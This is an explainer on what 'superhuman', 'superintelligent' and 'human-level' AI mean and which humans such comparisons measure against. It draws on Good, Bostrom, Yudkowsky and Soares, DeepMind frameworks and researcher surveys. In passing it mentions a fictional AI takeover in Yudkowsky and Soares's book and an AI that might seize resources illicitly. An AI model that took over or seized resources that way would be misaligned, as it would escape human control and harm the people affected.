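# Smarter-than-human, superhuman and superintelligent AI: what the terms mean and which humans they measure against

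## The terms and the five things a comparison with humans must specify

"Smarter-than-human AI", "superhuman AI" and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) are terms for artificial intelligence that outperforms people at intellectual work. All three describe a machine by comparing it with humans, so their meaning depends on which humans the machine has to beat, and at which tasks. A pocket calculator beats everyone alive at arithmetic and a good chess program beats everyone alive at chess, but hardly anyone would call either smarter than a human.

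A system can be superhuman at one task without having broad abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an early example of superhuman performance on a single task. Deep Blue had no other skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute note that it could not play checkers, a simpler game, let alone drive to the store and buy milk. They write this on the page *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They add that breadth comes in degrees. A variant of the first algorithm to master the board game Go went on to break records in chess and also did well at Atari video games, but it could not have driven to the store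 and bought milk either.

An AI is superhuman in a domain if it is better than the best humans in that field, as Deep Blue was at chess. This implies nothing about its ability in other fields. The field should be named, because "superhuman" alone suggests a great deal more. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast today's chess programs with a future AI that outperforms humans in all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn a similar distinction in 2014, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Bostrom noted that bats read sonar better than people do, and that calculators and chess programs outperform people at their specialties, but that a machine that could substitute for humans across the board would raise different issues.

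### Good's ultraintelligent machine

An early definition comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Good's argument depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity can also design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, still takes this passage as the basic statement of the idea. If the machine surpassed people at only most intellectual activities, machine design might be an exception, and the conclusion would not follow.

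Taken literally, though, "all" is impossible to satisfy, because two competent players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however intelligent they are. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a wiki entry that treats Good's term and "superintelligence" as names for one concept, allows for such cases in its definition. A superintelligence must, in every cognitive domain, either beat all humans by a significant margin or perform so well that nobody could do better.

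Good's phrase "any man however clever" is ambiguous in another way. It could mean the single cleverest person, compared with the machine at every activity, or the best person at each activity. The second standard is much harder to beat, since the best living mathematician and the best living novelist are unlikely to be the same person.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's two definitions

Good's definition requires a machine to be far better than the best people. Yudkowsky and Soares use separate terms for machines that are better and machines that are far better, and define both in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another page of the supplement.

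"Smarter-than-human AI" and "superhuman AI" are synonyms in their usage. Such an AI has what they call the "spark of generality", whatever separates humans from chimpanzees, and is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true. Its lead may be mild, and top humans may still do better at a few tasks, but it would outperform the most competent people in a fair comparison over a wide range of tricky tasks.

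Yudkowsky and Soares say elsewhere in the supplement that they use the word "intelligence" for capabilities and leave open what inner processes produce them. The "spark" is therefore easiest to read as the capability to learn, rather than as a hidden ingredient that no comparison could detect. Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much a system learns, not how much it knows, and illustrate this with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorizes the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth will do better everywhere else. If the spark is the capability to learn, a comparison made up entirely of familiar tasks could not show that a machine is smarter than human, because a system like Alice might win it.

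In the second definition, superintelligent AI is superhuman AI that vastly exceeds human intelligence. No individual or real-world group of people can compete with it in any practically important domain.

Yudkowsky and Soares call these "very rough definitions" that are good enough for their book, and they use "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably for most of it. The difference starts to matter in Part II, a story of an AI takeover in which the AIs begin weakly smarter than humans but not yet superintelligent. They wrote it this way to show that the events do not depend on superintelligence. Their lower threshold is common. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), also uses "superhuman AI" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and Chalmers uses "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

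### The five parts

A rough definition can be enough for a book's argument but not for deciding whether a particular system qualifies. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the presentation of the model GPT-6 Astra by welcoming the audience to the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence. The same day ARC Prize, the foundation behind a test on which the model had just set a record, wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI. They disagreed about what a system must do to count as AGI, not about the test score.

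Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, traces such disputes to parameters that definitions leave unstated. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves out at least three: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Definitions of this type also don't specify a set of tests, a rule for combining the results or a condition for success. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not support it, and the fifth, based on economic substitution for workers, could not be applied without data on labor. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so a second rater still needs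 to check the details, but scoring error is unlikely to explain such different results for a single claim.

Put together, these points give five parts that any comparison with humans has to specify. Chess shows what each one does.

The reference point is the human performance that the machine has to beat. In chess, it can be the highest Elo rating any human player has reached, which is Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. The task set is the collection of tasks on which the two sides compete, here chess games under the standard rules. The aggregation rule turns many results into one verdict, as a match score does by adding up wins and draws. The margin is how far ahead the machine must finish. Winning a long match by one point is a weaker result than never losing a game. The conditions are the time, money, tools, information and number of attempts that each side gets. Yudkowsky and Soares include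 conditions when they write that people cannot match the best chess programs "within the time limits of the game" or "unaided". Giving a grandmaster a year for every move, or a chess program to use, would change the comparison.

Chess players long ago agreed on rules that settle all five, so nobody argues about whether machines are better at chess. There are no such rules for intelligence in general. The table shows how much of the comparison Yudkowsky and Soares specify when they define superhuman AI.

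| Part | What Yudkowsky and Soares state | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | The smartest and most competent individual humans | Whether the AI faces one all-round person or the best performer at each task |
| Task set | A wide range of tricky tasks in solving problems and finding out what is true | Which tasks, and how many |
| Aggregation rule | The AI is better "overall" and may lose a few tasks | How many losses are too many, and whether to count wins or average scores |
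| Margin | The AI is "clearly" better, though a mild lead is enough | How large a lead has to be before it is clear |
| Conditions | The comparison is "fair" | The time, money, tools, information and attempts for each side |

Of the five items, the reference point is the most firmly specified. The aggregation rule is much weaker, which matters most for systems with uneven abilities. An AI that narrowly wins ninety tasks and fails ten disastrously is ahead if the judges count wins, but may be behind if they average the scores. Yudkowsky and Soares could not easily supply a rule. They agree with their critics, in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, that intelligence is not a single number, and they say they have no way of quantifying challenges and environments that would make generality a formal notion. They reply that humans still outclass chimpanzees, even though nobody has agreed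 on a scale. That is a fair answer when the difference is large, because any sensible rule would produce the same ranking. It helps much less with an AI that is only mildly ahead, which the term "superhuman AI" also covers.

Their definition of superintelligence avoids this difficulty by requiring that no person or group can compete with the system in any practically important domain. Nobody then has to weigh wins against losses, and one important domain in which people can still compete is enough to refute the claim. The definition doesn't specify the conditions of the comparison or the size of the groups.

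In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) raise the same questions ("on what tasks?", "compared to which humans?"). They don't discuss them at length, but they do indicate the standard they have in mind. An ASI should reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The cutoff date is needed because technology makes people more capable, and without one the humans could in principle build an ASI first and let it do the task. AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold fall short of this standard because each is superhuman in only one domain.

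*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further and turns its top level, superintelligence, into formulas. The reference point is a set of vetted teams of human experts, or the best existing automated systems. Both sides work through the same battery of tests under the same limits on infrastructure and price. The battery consists of families of tasks, and for each family the margin is

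m = (average score of the AI − average score of the experts) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task gaps, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The AI wins a family when m reaches a threshold such as 2, and a further formula gives the share of families it has won. To count as superintelligent it must surpass the experts in all of them, and must also meet conditions on self-improvement and coordination that have nothing to do with human performance.

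A comparison can therefore specify all five parts. But the margin in this formula measures how sure one can be that the AI is ahead, whereas Good's "far surpass" and Yudkowsky and Soares's "vastly outstrips" concern how far ahead it is. Suppose an AI leads the experts by 5 points on average, and its lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10. With 10 tasks in the family, σ is about 3.2 and m about 1.6, so the AI fails. With 40 tasks, σ is about 1.6 and m about 3.2, so the AI passes with the same 5-point lead.

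### AGI and ASI

AGI is a lower bar than ASI. The introductory website AISafety.info describes AGI as AI whose intelligence covers about as wide a range of domains as a human's, and calls superintelligence "by far the highest bar" among the terms it compares. For Genewein and colleagues, an AGI performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI beats large groups of experts on virtually all of them. Both are broad, unlike a chess program, and they differ mainly in which humans they are compared with and by what margin. An AGI may still be superhuman in many single domains, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first one to be. Yudkowsky and Soares usually avoid the terms "AGI" and "human-level intelligence" because each could reasonably mean several different things.

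## Why "human-level intelligence" is a poor term

"Human-level intelligence" specifies only one of the five parts of a comparison, the reference point, and even that is vague because "human" could mean almost anyone. The term therefore doesn't clearly separate machines that are worse than people from machines that are better. Critics also object that it misrepresents how machines develop, confuses breadth of ability with quality of performance, and leads people to dismiss capable systems. Some of these objections are much stronger than others, and some apply equally to "superhuman".

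### Skills that improve at different rates

A capability profile is a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks. It is uneven, or jagged, when it differs greatly from the human pattern. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), described the AI systems of the time as far better than people at rapid arithmetic and memory tasks but worse at abstract reasoning and creative problem-solving. The pattern has since changed but is still uneven. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI systems had beaten human experts at an AI safety research problem without help, and in some situations predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work. They still had many weaknesses.

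In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), a post for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace explained that if a machine's skills develop independently and at different rates, it will be far better than humans at many of them by the time it acquires the last human skill. A "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than any person at arithmetic. The term suggests a machine evenly matched with people, but an AI at least as good as people at everything would be extremely superhuman by ordinary standards.

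The argument is easy to put in symbols. Suppose a machine reaches human level at skill *i* in year t_i and then improves by r_i points a year. It has the full set of human skills only in year T, when it acquires the last one. Its lead at skill *i* is then

lead_i = r_i × (T − t_i)

A machine might match people at programming in year 3, keep gaining 5 points a year at it, and match people at plumbing only in year 10. By then it would be 35 points ahead of them at programming and level with them only at plumbing, the skill it acquired last.

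The formula also shows that the argument makes two assumptions. First, a skill must have room for improvement above the human level, which tic-tac-toe does not. Second, AI must reach human level in different skills at different times. If one underlying ability raised all the skills together, every lead would be small. Aguirre accepts that cognitive abilities may be correlated, but adds that the correlations are imperfect and may be quite different in AI. AI researchers have expected skills to arrive at different times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which researchers forecast when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. They gave most of the tasks at least even odds within ten years, but thought it would be 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home.

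Grace's conclusion also follows only if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every skill. A looser reading would let strengths make up for weaknesses. In its definition of human-level AI, AI Impacts (2014) calls this reading "competitive with a human" and says people rarely use it because companies already pay more for some machines than they would for a person, so a microscope might count as superhuman. A machine can be worth as much as a worker without having any of the traits that make advanced AI important, such as agency or the ability to displace people from their jobs.

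AI Impacts therefore keeps the every-skill reading but warns that predictions about human-level AI may start to come true before any system qualifies. A machine with every human skill except plumbing would not qualify, yet it could transform most office work, so "human-level AI" is a poor marker of when to expect large effects.

### What the machine costs to run

Grace's second complaint is that people use the phrase for two different machines, one that reproduces human cognitive behavior at any cost and one that does so for the price of a human. The first could come years before the second and would matter much less to the economy, but people often imagine that both will arrive together because they have no separate words for them. The title of her post uses a more exact term, "at-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI", in which "at least" covers the uneven profile of abilities and "at human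 cost" covers the price. She doesn't insist on this term, and ends by asking readers whether the two machines need different names.

A definition of human-level AI has to specify cost, because the relevant cost depends on the question. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year. Such a system could matter a great deal for how people react to AI, or for whether an AI might seize resources illicitly, but it would not replace any office workers. Forecasts about employment, very fast economic growth or the legitimate use of AI to speed up AI research depend on AI that costs no more than a person.

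The delay between the two depends on the starting price and how quickly it falls. If the price halves every year, a system that costs ten times as much as a worker will cost the same as the worker in a little over three years, and one that costs a thousand times as much will take about ten. AI Impacts noted that few applications cost more than ten times as much as a human to run, which suggests a short delay. But some cost more, and an early system might also be much slower than a person, so AI Impacts drew no firm conclusion about the delay.

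Later definitions often include a cost condition, but the condition varies. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts and forecasters, allows an AGI to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labor (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Grace and colleagues' survey requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. A system that costs three times a worker's wage meets the first condition but not the second.

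A cost condition also doesn't specify how good the work must be. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. If that AI doesn't count as human-level, AI could replace all workers without ever reaching human level. If it does count, the definition needs a separate limit on how much worse the work may be.

### Which human

Aguirre's more basic objection is that there is no "human level", because people differ so much in their ability to do any given kind of cognitive work.

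Chess programs spent years within the range of human ability, so any date for when they reached "human level" is arbitrary. In 1991, a chess program on a home computer played about as well as a strong amateur, which made it far better than most people and far worse than the world champion. Six years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs did not begin to play human-level chess on any exact day, but that they had clearly passed that point once they could crush the world champion.

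Aguirre is right that "human level" names a range, but saying there is "no human level" overstates the case. Even without a single human level, we can say that a chess program that loses to every adult is below the range and one that beats every grandmaster is above it. The phrase fails for systems in between, which are the ones people argue about.

One fix is to say which humans the AI is being compared with. Aguirre does this by proposing replacement terms for general-purpose AI, starting with "human-competitive" and then "expert-competitive". "Full" AGI, or super-human general-purpose AI, can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Aguirre stresses that no single person has that kind of intelligence, which is closer to the combined intelligence of a large group of top experts.

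A better label than "human-level" helps only if its definition stays fixed. Aguirre's text describes human-competitive AI as working at the level of a typical professional, but the accompanying table lists it as average human level. These standards are very different for drafting a contract or reading an X-ray, since the average human has never learned to do either.

### Generality and performance

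"Human-level AI" is also a common synonym for AGI. This use combines two separate properties, generality (the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do) and performance (how well it does them).

A program with no general intelligence can be par-human in a narrow domain, meaning that it sometimes beats people and sometimes loses to them. The chess programs of 1991, for example, were par-human against strong amateurs. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Taboo human-level intelligence* gives the more recent example of AI programs for the strategy game Diplomacy, which were better than many human players but not as good as the best.

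Conversely, a system could be able to learn almost any kind of task and still do all of them worse than people. This is hard to picture because nature offers no clear example. Chimpanzees are so much less general than humans that the only general intelligence anyone has observed is our own, which is human-level by definition. AI need not develop the same way. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that GPT-5 was more general than earlier AIs but still less general at reasoning than a human child, even though it could recite from far more textbooks. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5, but the example shows why a single level cannot describe a system's breadth, knowledge and reasoning all at once.

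AI Impacts defines human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, but notes that people also apply "human-level" to a narrower set of abilities, such as doing AI research. Without context, a reader can't tell which is meant. "Human-equivalent" is worse, because it suggests a humanlike balance of abilities, as if the machine were about as good at arithmetic as at conversation.

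Definitions can avoid the problem by stating breadth and performance separately. For example, in an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including kinds it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026).

### Dismissing a system for one missing skill

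*Taboo human-level intelligence* is mainly about how the phrase affects arguments about danger. The post describes two ways of playing down an AI. One is to point to something it can't do, such as inventing a new salsa recipe, even though it explains jokes very well. The other is to compare it with the best specialists, by objecting, for example, that it wins at Diplomacy but not against the top players. If being human-level required beating the best person at everything, no human would qualify. An AI also doesn't need to be a great composer or art historian to be dangerous.

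The post adds that a vague phrase encourages people to read into it whatever they think all human minds share, which for many will include consciousness. They may then conclude that AI becomes dangerous only when it becomes conscious, which doesn't follow.

Under an every-skill definition, a single missing skill does show that a system isn't human-level. A missing skill also matters in practice whenever a job depends on it. For example, a robot that can't stop bleeding can't do a surgeon's job. But it is a mistake to conclude that a system isn't capable enough to matter just because it isn't human-level. AI Impacts makes a similar point about waiters. If a few customers go on preferring human waiters, AI will not have fully matched people at the job, but this will make almost no difference.

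The evidence that the phrase causes such mistakes is thin. The post's examples are imagined remarks, and it has no data on how often people reason this way or whether they would stop if they used another term. Anyone who sets a threshold at "all tasks" can make the same mistake, whatever they call the threshold. Still, the phrase does seem to interrupt discussions in a predictable way, when somebody objects that AIs won't have a humanlike balance of abilities and the original subject is lost.

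### How wording changes forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers provide better evidence that definitions matter. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of the people they contacted took part. They randomly assigned each participant one of two questions about when machines would outperform people at everything.

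One question, answered by 1,714 people, was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, answered by 774 people, was about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what society would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

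Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for every task and 69 years later, in 2116, for every occupation.

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation can't come later than HLMI. Yet in all four rounds of the survey, respondents have predicted that it will. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports on the latest round, which the researchers conducted in December 2024 with 1,580 respondents and published in September 2026.

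| Survey year | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Nobody knows why respondents answered the two questions differently. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) point to two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. And before the question on full automation, respondents had to think about specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and name one that machines would take over last, which may have made them more cautious. The earlier preprint also suggests that people may think of physical work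 when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or that they may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

The format of a question also affects the answers. Some respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, while others were given years and asked for probabilities. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, but the first group's answers put a 50% chance of it 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. This can't explain the difference between tasks and occupations, because the published dates combine both formats, but it shows that a careful definition isn't enough to produce stable answers. Grace's team had also tested the questions by asking people to think aloud while answering, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

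The survey's two questions explicitly defined what should be nearly the same event, yet they produced forecasts decades apart. An undefined phrase like "human-level intelligence" gives even less assurance that respondents have the same event in mind. This evidence is indirect, because neither question used the phrase. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against quoting a single median year. It suggests combining the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible.

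All these forecasts are out of date. The latest round was more than 18 months old when it was published, and *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts and superforecasters had both expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than actually occurred. Newer surveys disagree even more widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050. In the Cybernews survey five months later, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI, defined by the lower standard of a well-trained person, already existed. Different people answered these two surveys,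 so their definitions can explain only part of the disagreement.

### What can be said for the term

Defenders of "human-level" can say people understand it well enough. An explainer of AI terms on the Effective Altruism Forum defines human-level AI as AI that can solve most of the cognitive problems an average human can solve. Commenters on *Taboo human-level intelligence* give similar readings. One has always taken it to mean the median or mean human. Another takes it to mean anywhere from the 10th to the 100th percentile on the cognitive tasks under discussion, and finds it useful for hypothetical systems that are neither clearly below nor clearly above people.

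A third commenter, however, quotes the definition behind a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. It requires a machine to compete against three graduate students, in physics, mathematics and computer science, from leading research universities. Expert interviewers question all four for two hours, everyone may use the internet, and a neutral party scores the answers blind. The machine must outscore at least two of the students. The commenter, who has a physics degree from such a university, was not confident of passing. A machine with the abilities of a median adult would count as human-level for the first two commenters but would fail the Metaculus test.

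The Metaculus test shows that the phrase can have a precise meaning, because it specifies the people, the conditions and the rule for deciding the winner. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom were also fairly precise when they surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. Their questionnaire, printed in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defined HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

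But the term's meaning then depends entirely on the definition, and the same label can be given different definitions. Grace and colleagues use the abbreviation HLMI for a much harder standard, which requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, the "H" stands for "human-level" instead of "high-level". The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also expands it as "human-level", but defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, with no mention of cost.

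Specialists mix these definitions up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year difference in Grace and colleagues' survey but attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition to it, which changes what the finding means. A long delay between a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person and one that can carry out all of them better would be unsurprising. The survey's actual result is strange because its two definitions are so close.

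The best defence of "human-level" is that "superhuman" depends on a human level too. AI Impacts defines a superhuman system as meaningfully more capable than a human-level system, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their preferred terms assume a human reference point. If variation among people made every human level meaningless, "superhuman" would be meaningless as well. But "superhuman" depends only on the top of the human range, which is easier to locate than a point inside it. In chess, for example, it was unclear in 1991 whether computers were at human level, but clear in 1997 that they had reached the top of the human range.

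Comparisons are still possible despite the variation among people, but they should name the people they measure against. A careful definition can also specify cost and breadth. AI's uneven profile of skills is harder to deal with. If a definition requires every human skill, the first machine to meet it will be far ahead of people at most of them. A definition that permits gaps needs limits on their number and seriousness. "Superhuman" has this problem too, but it doesn't suggest that the machine and humans are evenly matched.

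## Which humans: from the median adult to all of humanity

Definitions of advanced AI use different human reference points, from an ordinary worker to the whole species. A higher reference point usually excludes systems that a lower one includes. The order isn't perfect, because a large group is not better than a single person at everything.

### The typical worker

Müller and Bostrom set one of the lowest reference points by defining "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, their report on the survey that used this definition, explains that they avoided the phrase "human-level" because it was elusive and provoked resistance. Even so, one expert wrote back that they didn't know what a "typical human" was, and answered only after some persuasion.

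The expert had a point, since a typical human can't fly an airliner or remove an appendix. An AI could match that person at many professions while being useless at them. The definition makes more sense if it refers to a typical member of each profession, but that is a far higher standard. Müller and Bostrom also came to think they should have explained "most". An AI that can do most of the professions on a list may not be able to do the jobs most people have, because a few common jobs employ a large share of workers.

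For superintelligence, the survey used a much higher reference point. Respondents assumed that HLMI exists and estimated the probability that it would be followed by machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years. Among respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, the medians were lower, at 5% and 50%.

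The second definition replaces the typical human with every human and "at least as well" with "greatly surpasses", but it still covers only "most" professions. An AI could therefore be superintelligent in this sense and still do worse than people in a large minority of professions. The respondents' answers also include the time AI would need to build up a large lead over the best person, so they can't be used to work out how long respondents thought it would take to get from the typical person's level to the best person's.

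### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues pointed out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that a popular definition of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, leaves open "which people?" They tried to be more exact with a framework, developed at Google DeepMind, that has five levels of performance above "No AI".

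| Level | Reference point | Examples with narrow abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
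| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

A general system at level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, still lists the cutoffs as a way to grade AI agents.

The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, for example, the comparison is with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes a great difference for rare skills. Suppose that a share *s* of adults have a skill, and that an AI outperforms a share *p* of them as well as everybody who lacks the skill. The share of all adults that it outperforms is then

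(1 − s) + s × p

If one adult in a hundred can program, an AI that beats half of all programmers is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but at the 99.5th percentile of all adults. An AI worse than every programmer but better than people who can't program is still at the 99th percentile of all adults.

Genewein and colleagues overlook this difference when they equate their AGI, which performs like the median human, with Morris and colleagues' Competent level. The median human can't program, but an AI at the Competent level programs as well as the median programmer. The two standards are almost the same for skills that nearly everyone has, such as following a conversation.

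Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it works with a high degree of autonomy and does better than humans at most of the work that has economic value, but the charter doesn't specify which humans. Morris and colleagues think this standard best matches their Exceptional level, and that many other definitions of AGI best match their Competent level. On this reading, an AI as good as the median professional at most tasks would be AGI by many definitions but two levels below OpenAI's standard.

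The 99th percentile is well below the top. If 200,000 people have a skill, about 2,000 of them are at or above the 99th percentile, and an AI has to beat all of them to reach level 5. Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue at level 4, perhaps because it lost one of the six games in its 1997 match against Kasparov.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a more recent proposal from the same company, would compare AI with a broader group of people, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A general sample is suitable because the proposal covers ten broad faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, that everyone has to some degree. An AI that scored above the sample's median on all ten would do at least as well as half of the sample on each faculty.

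Researchers can learn little about the best humans from a sample like this. An AI at the 99th percentile in every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. If one adult in 100,000 is a research mathematician, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Burnell and colleagues also mention a stronger test, in which the AI must equal the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. To make a claim about top humans, researchers need to recruit them deliberately.

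### The best individuals

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. An AI that only equaled the best physicist, the best novelist and the best diplomat would not qualify. He also compared superintelligence with "the best human brains" in an essay on the website Edge.

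Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* dropped the comparison with the best brains from the definition. As he and Müller quote it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the new definition says that a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every domain of interest. Bostrom called this definition tentative.

Taken literally, the change makes the standard vaguer, because it could now be easier or harder to meet. If "humans" means typical humans, an AI that equals the best expert in every field is already a superintelligence, since top experts greatly exceed typical people in their own fields, but the 1998 definition excludes that AI. If "humans" means people working together, the standard is harder to meet than the old one, because the AI must also beat laboratories and companies.

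Bostrom probably didn't intend to set a lower standard in 2014. He and Müller conducted their survey partly for his book of that year, and their question about superintelligence refers to "every human". But the 2014 definition doesn't specify which humans it means, so anyone who quotes it by itself has to decide.

### Corporations and democracies

If superintelligence only requires doing things that no individual can do, a company might qualify. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in a Harvard talk in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that individual humans lack. One of his examples was kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. No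 line worker can learn everything that goes into making a car, but workers who receive well-chosen information about the wider process can improve their own part of it.

Weyl wanted to change how engineers build AI. He thinks AI systems become dangerous and less useful when engineers separate them from people. He would rather treat AI as another way of extending human relationships. That advice could be right whether or not a corporation meets any standard definition of superintelligence.

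Bostrom explained in 1998 why companies and the scientific community don't meet his definition of superintelligence. They can do things that no individual can, he wrote, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

The better reply is that even a well-run company doesn't outperform people in nearly every domain, which definitions of superintelligence generally require. Whether a company is an "intellect" depends on what the word means. Weyl cares less about whether a system completes tasks as a human would than about whether it monitors itself and responds to new information with an internal logic, and a well-run company arguably does both.

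*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, helps explain why. Groups do best at tasks they can split into parts and complete in parallel. Ten people searching the internet for one fact will find it only a little sooner than one person would, while a person who could work ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. Organizations are also slower than their members. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but the company contributes only the procedures and incentives it worked out beforehand, perhaps over months or years.

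Bostrom's 2014 book allows for "collective superintelligence", made up of many smaller intellects. But AISafety.info notes that he reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups, so corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. Weyl is right that groups can do a great deal that individuals can't, which is a good reason for a definition of superintelligence to include groups among the humans that an AI has to beat.

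### Large organizations

Yudkowsky and Soares include real-world groups in their definition of superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues describe the human comparison group in more detail. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so it is unclear whether to compare it with one person or with many. Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by requiring an ASI to outperform large groups of experts.

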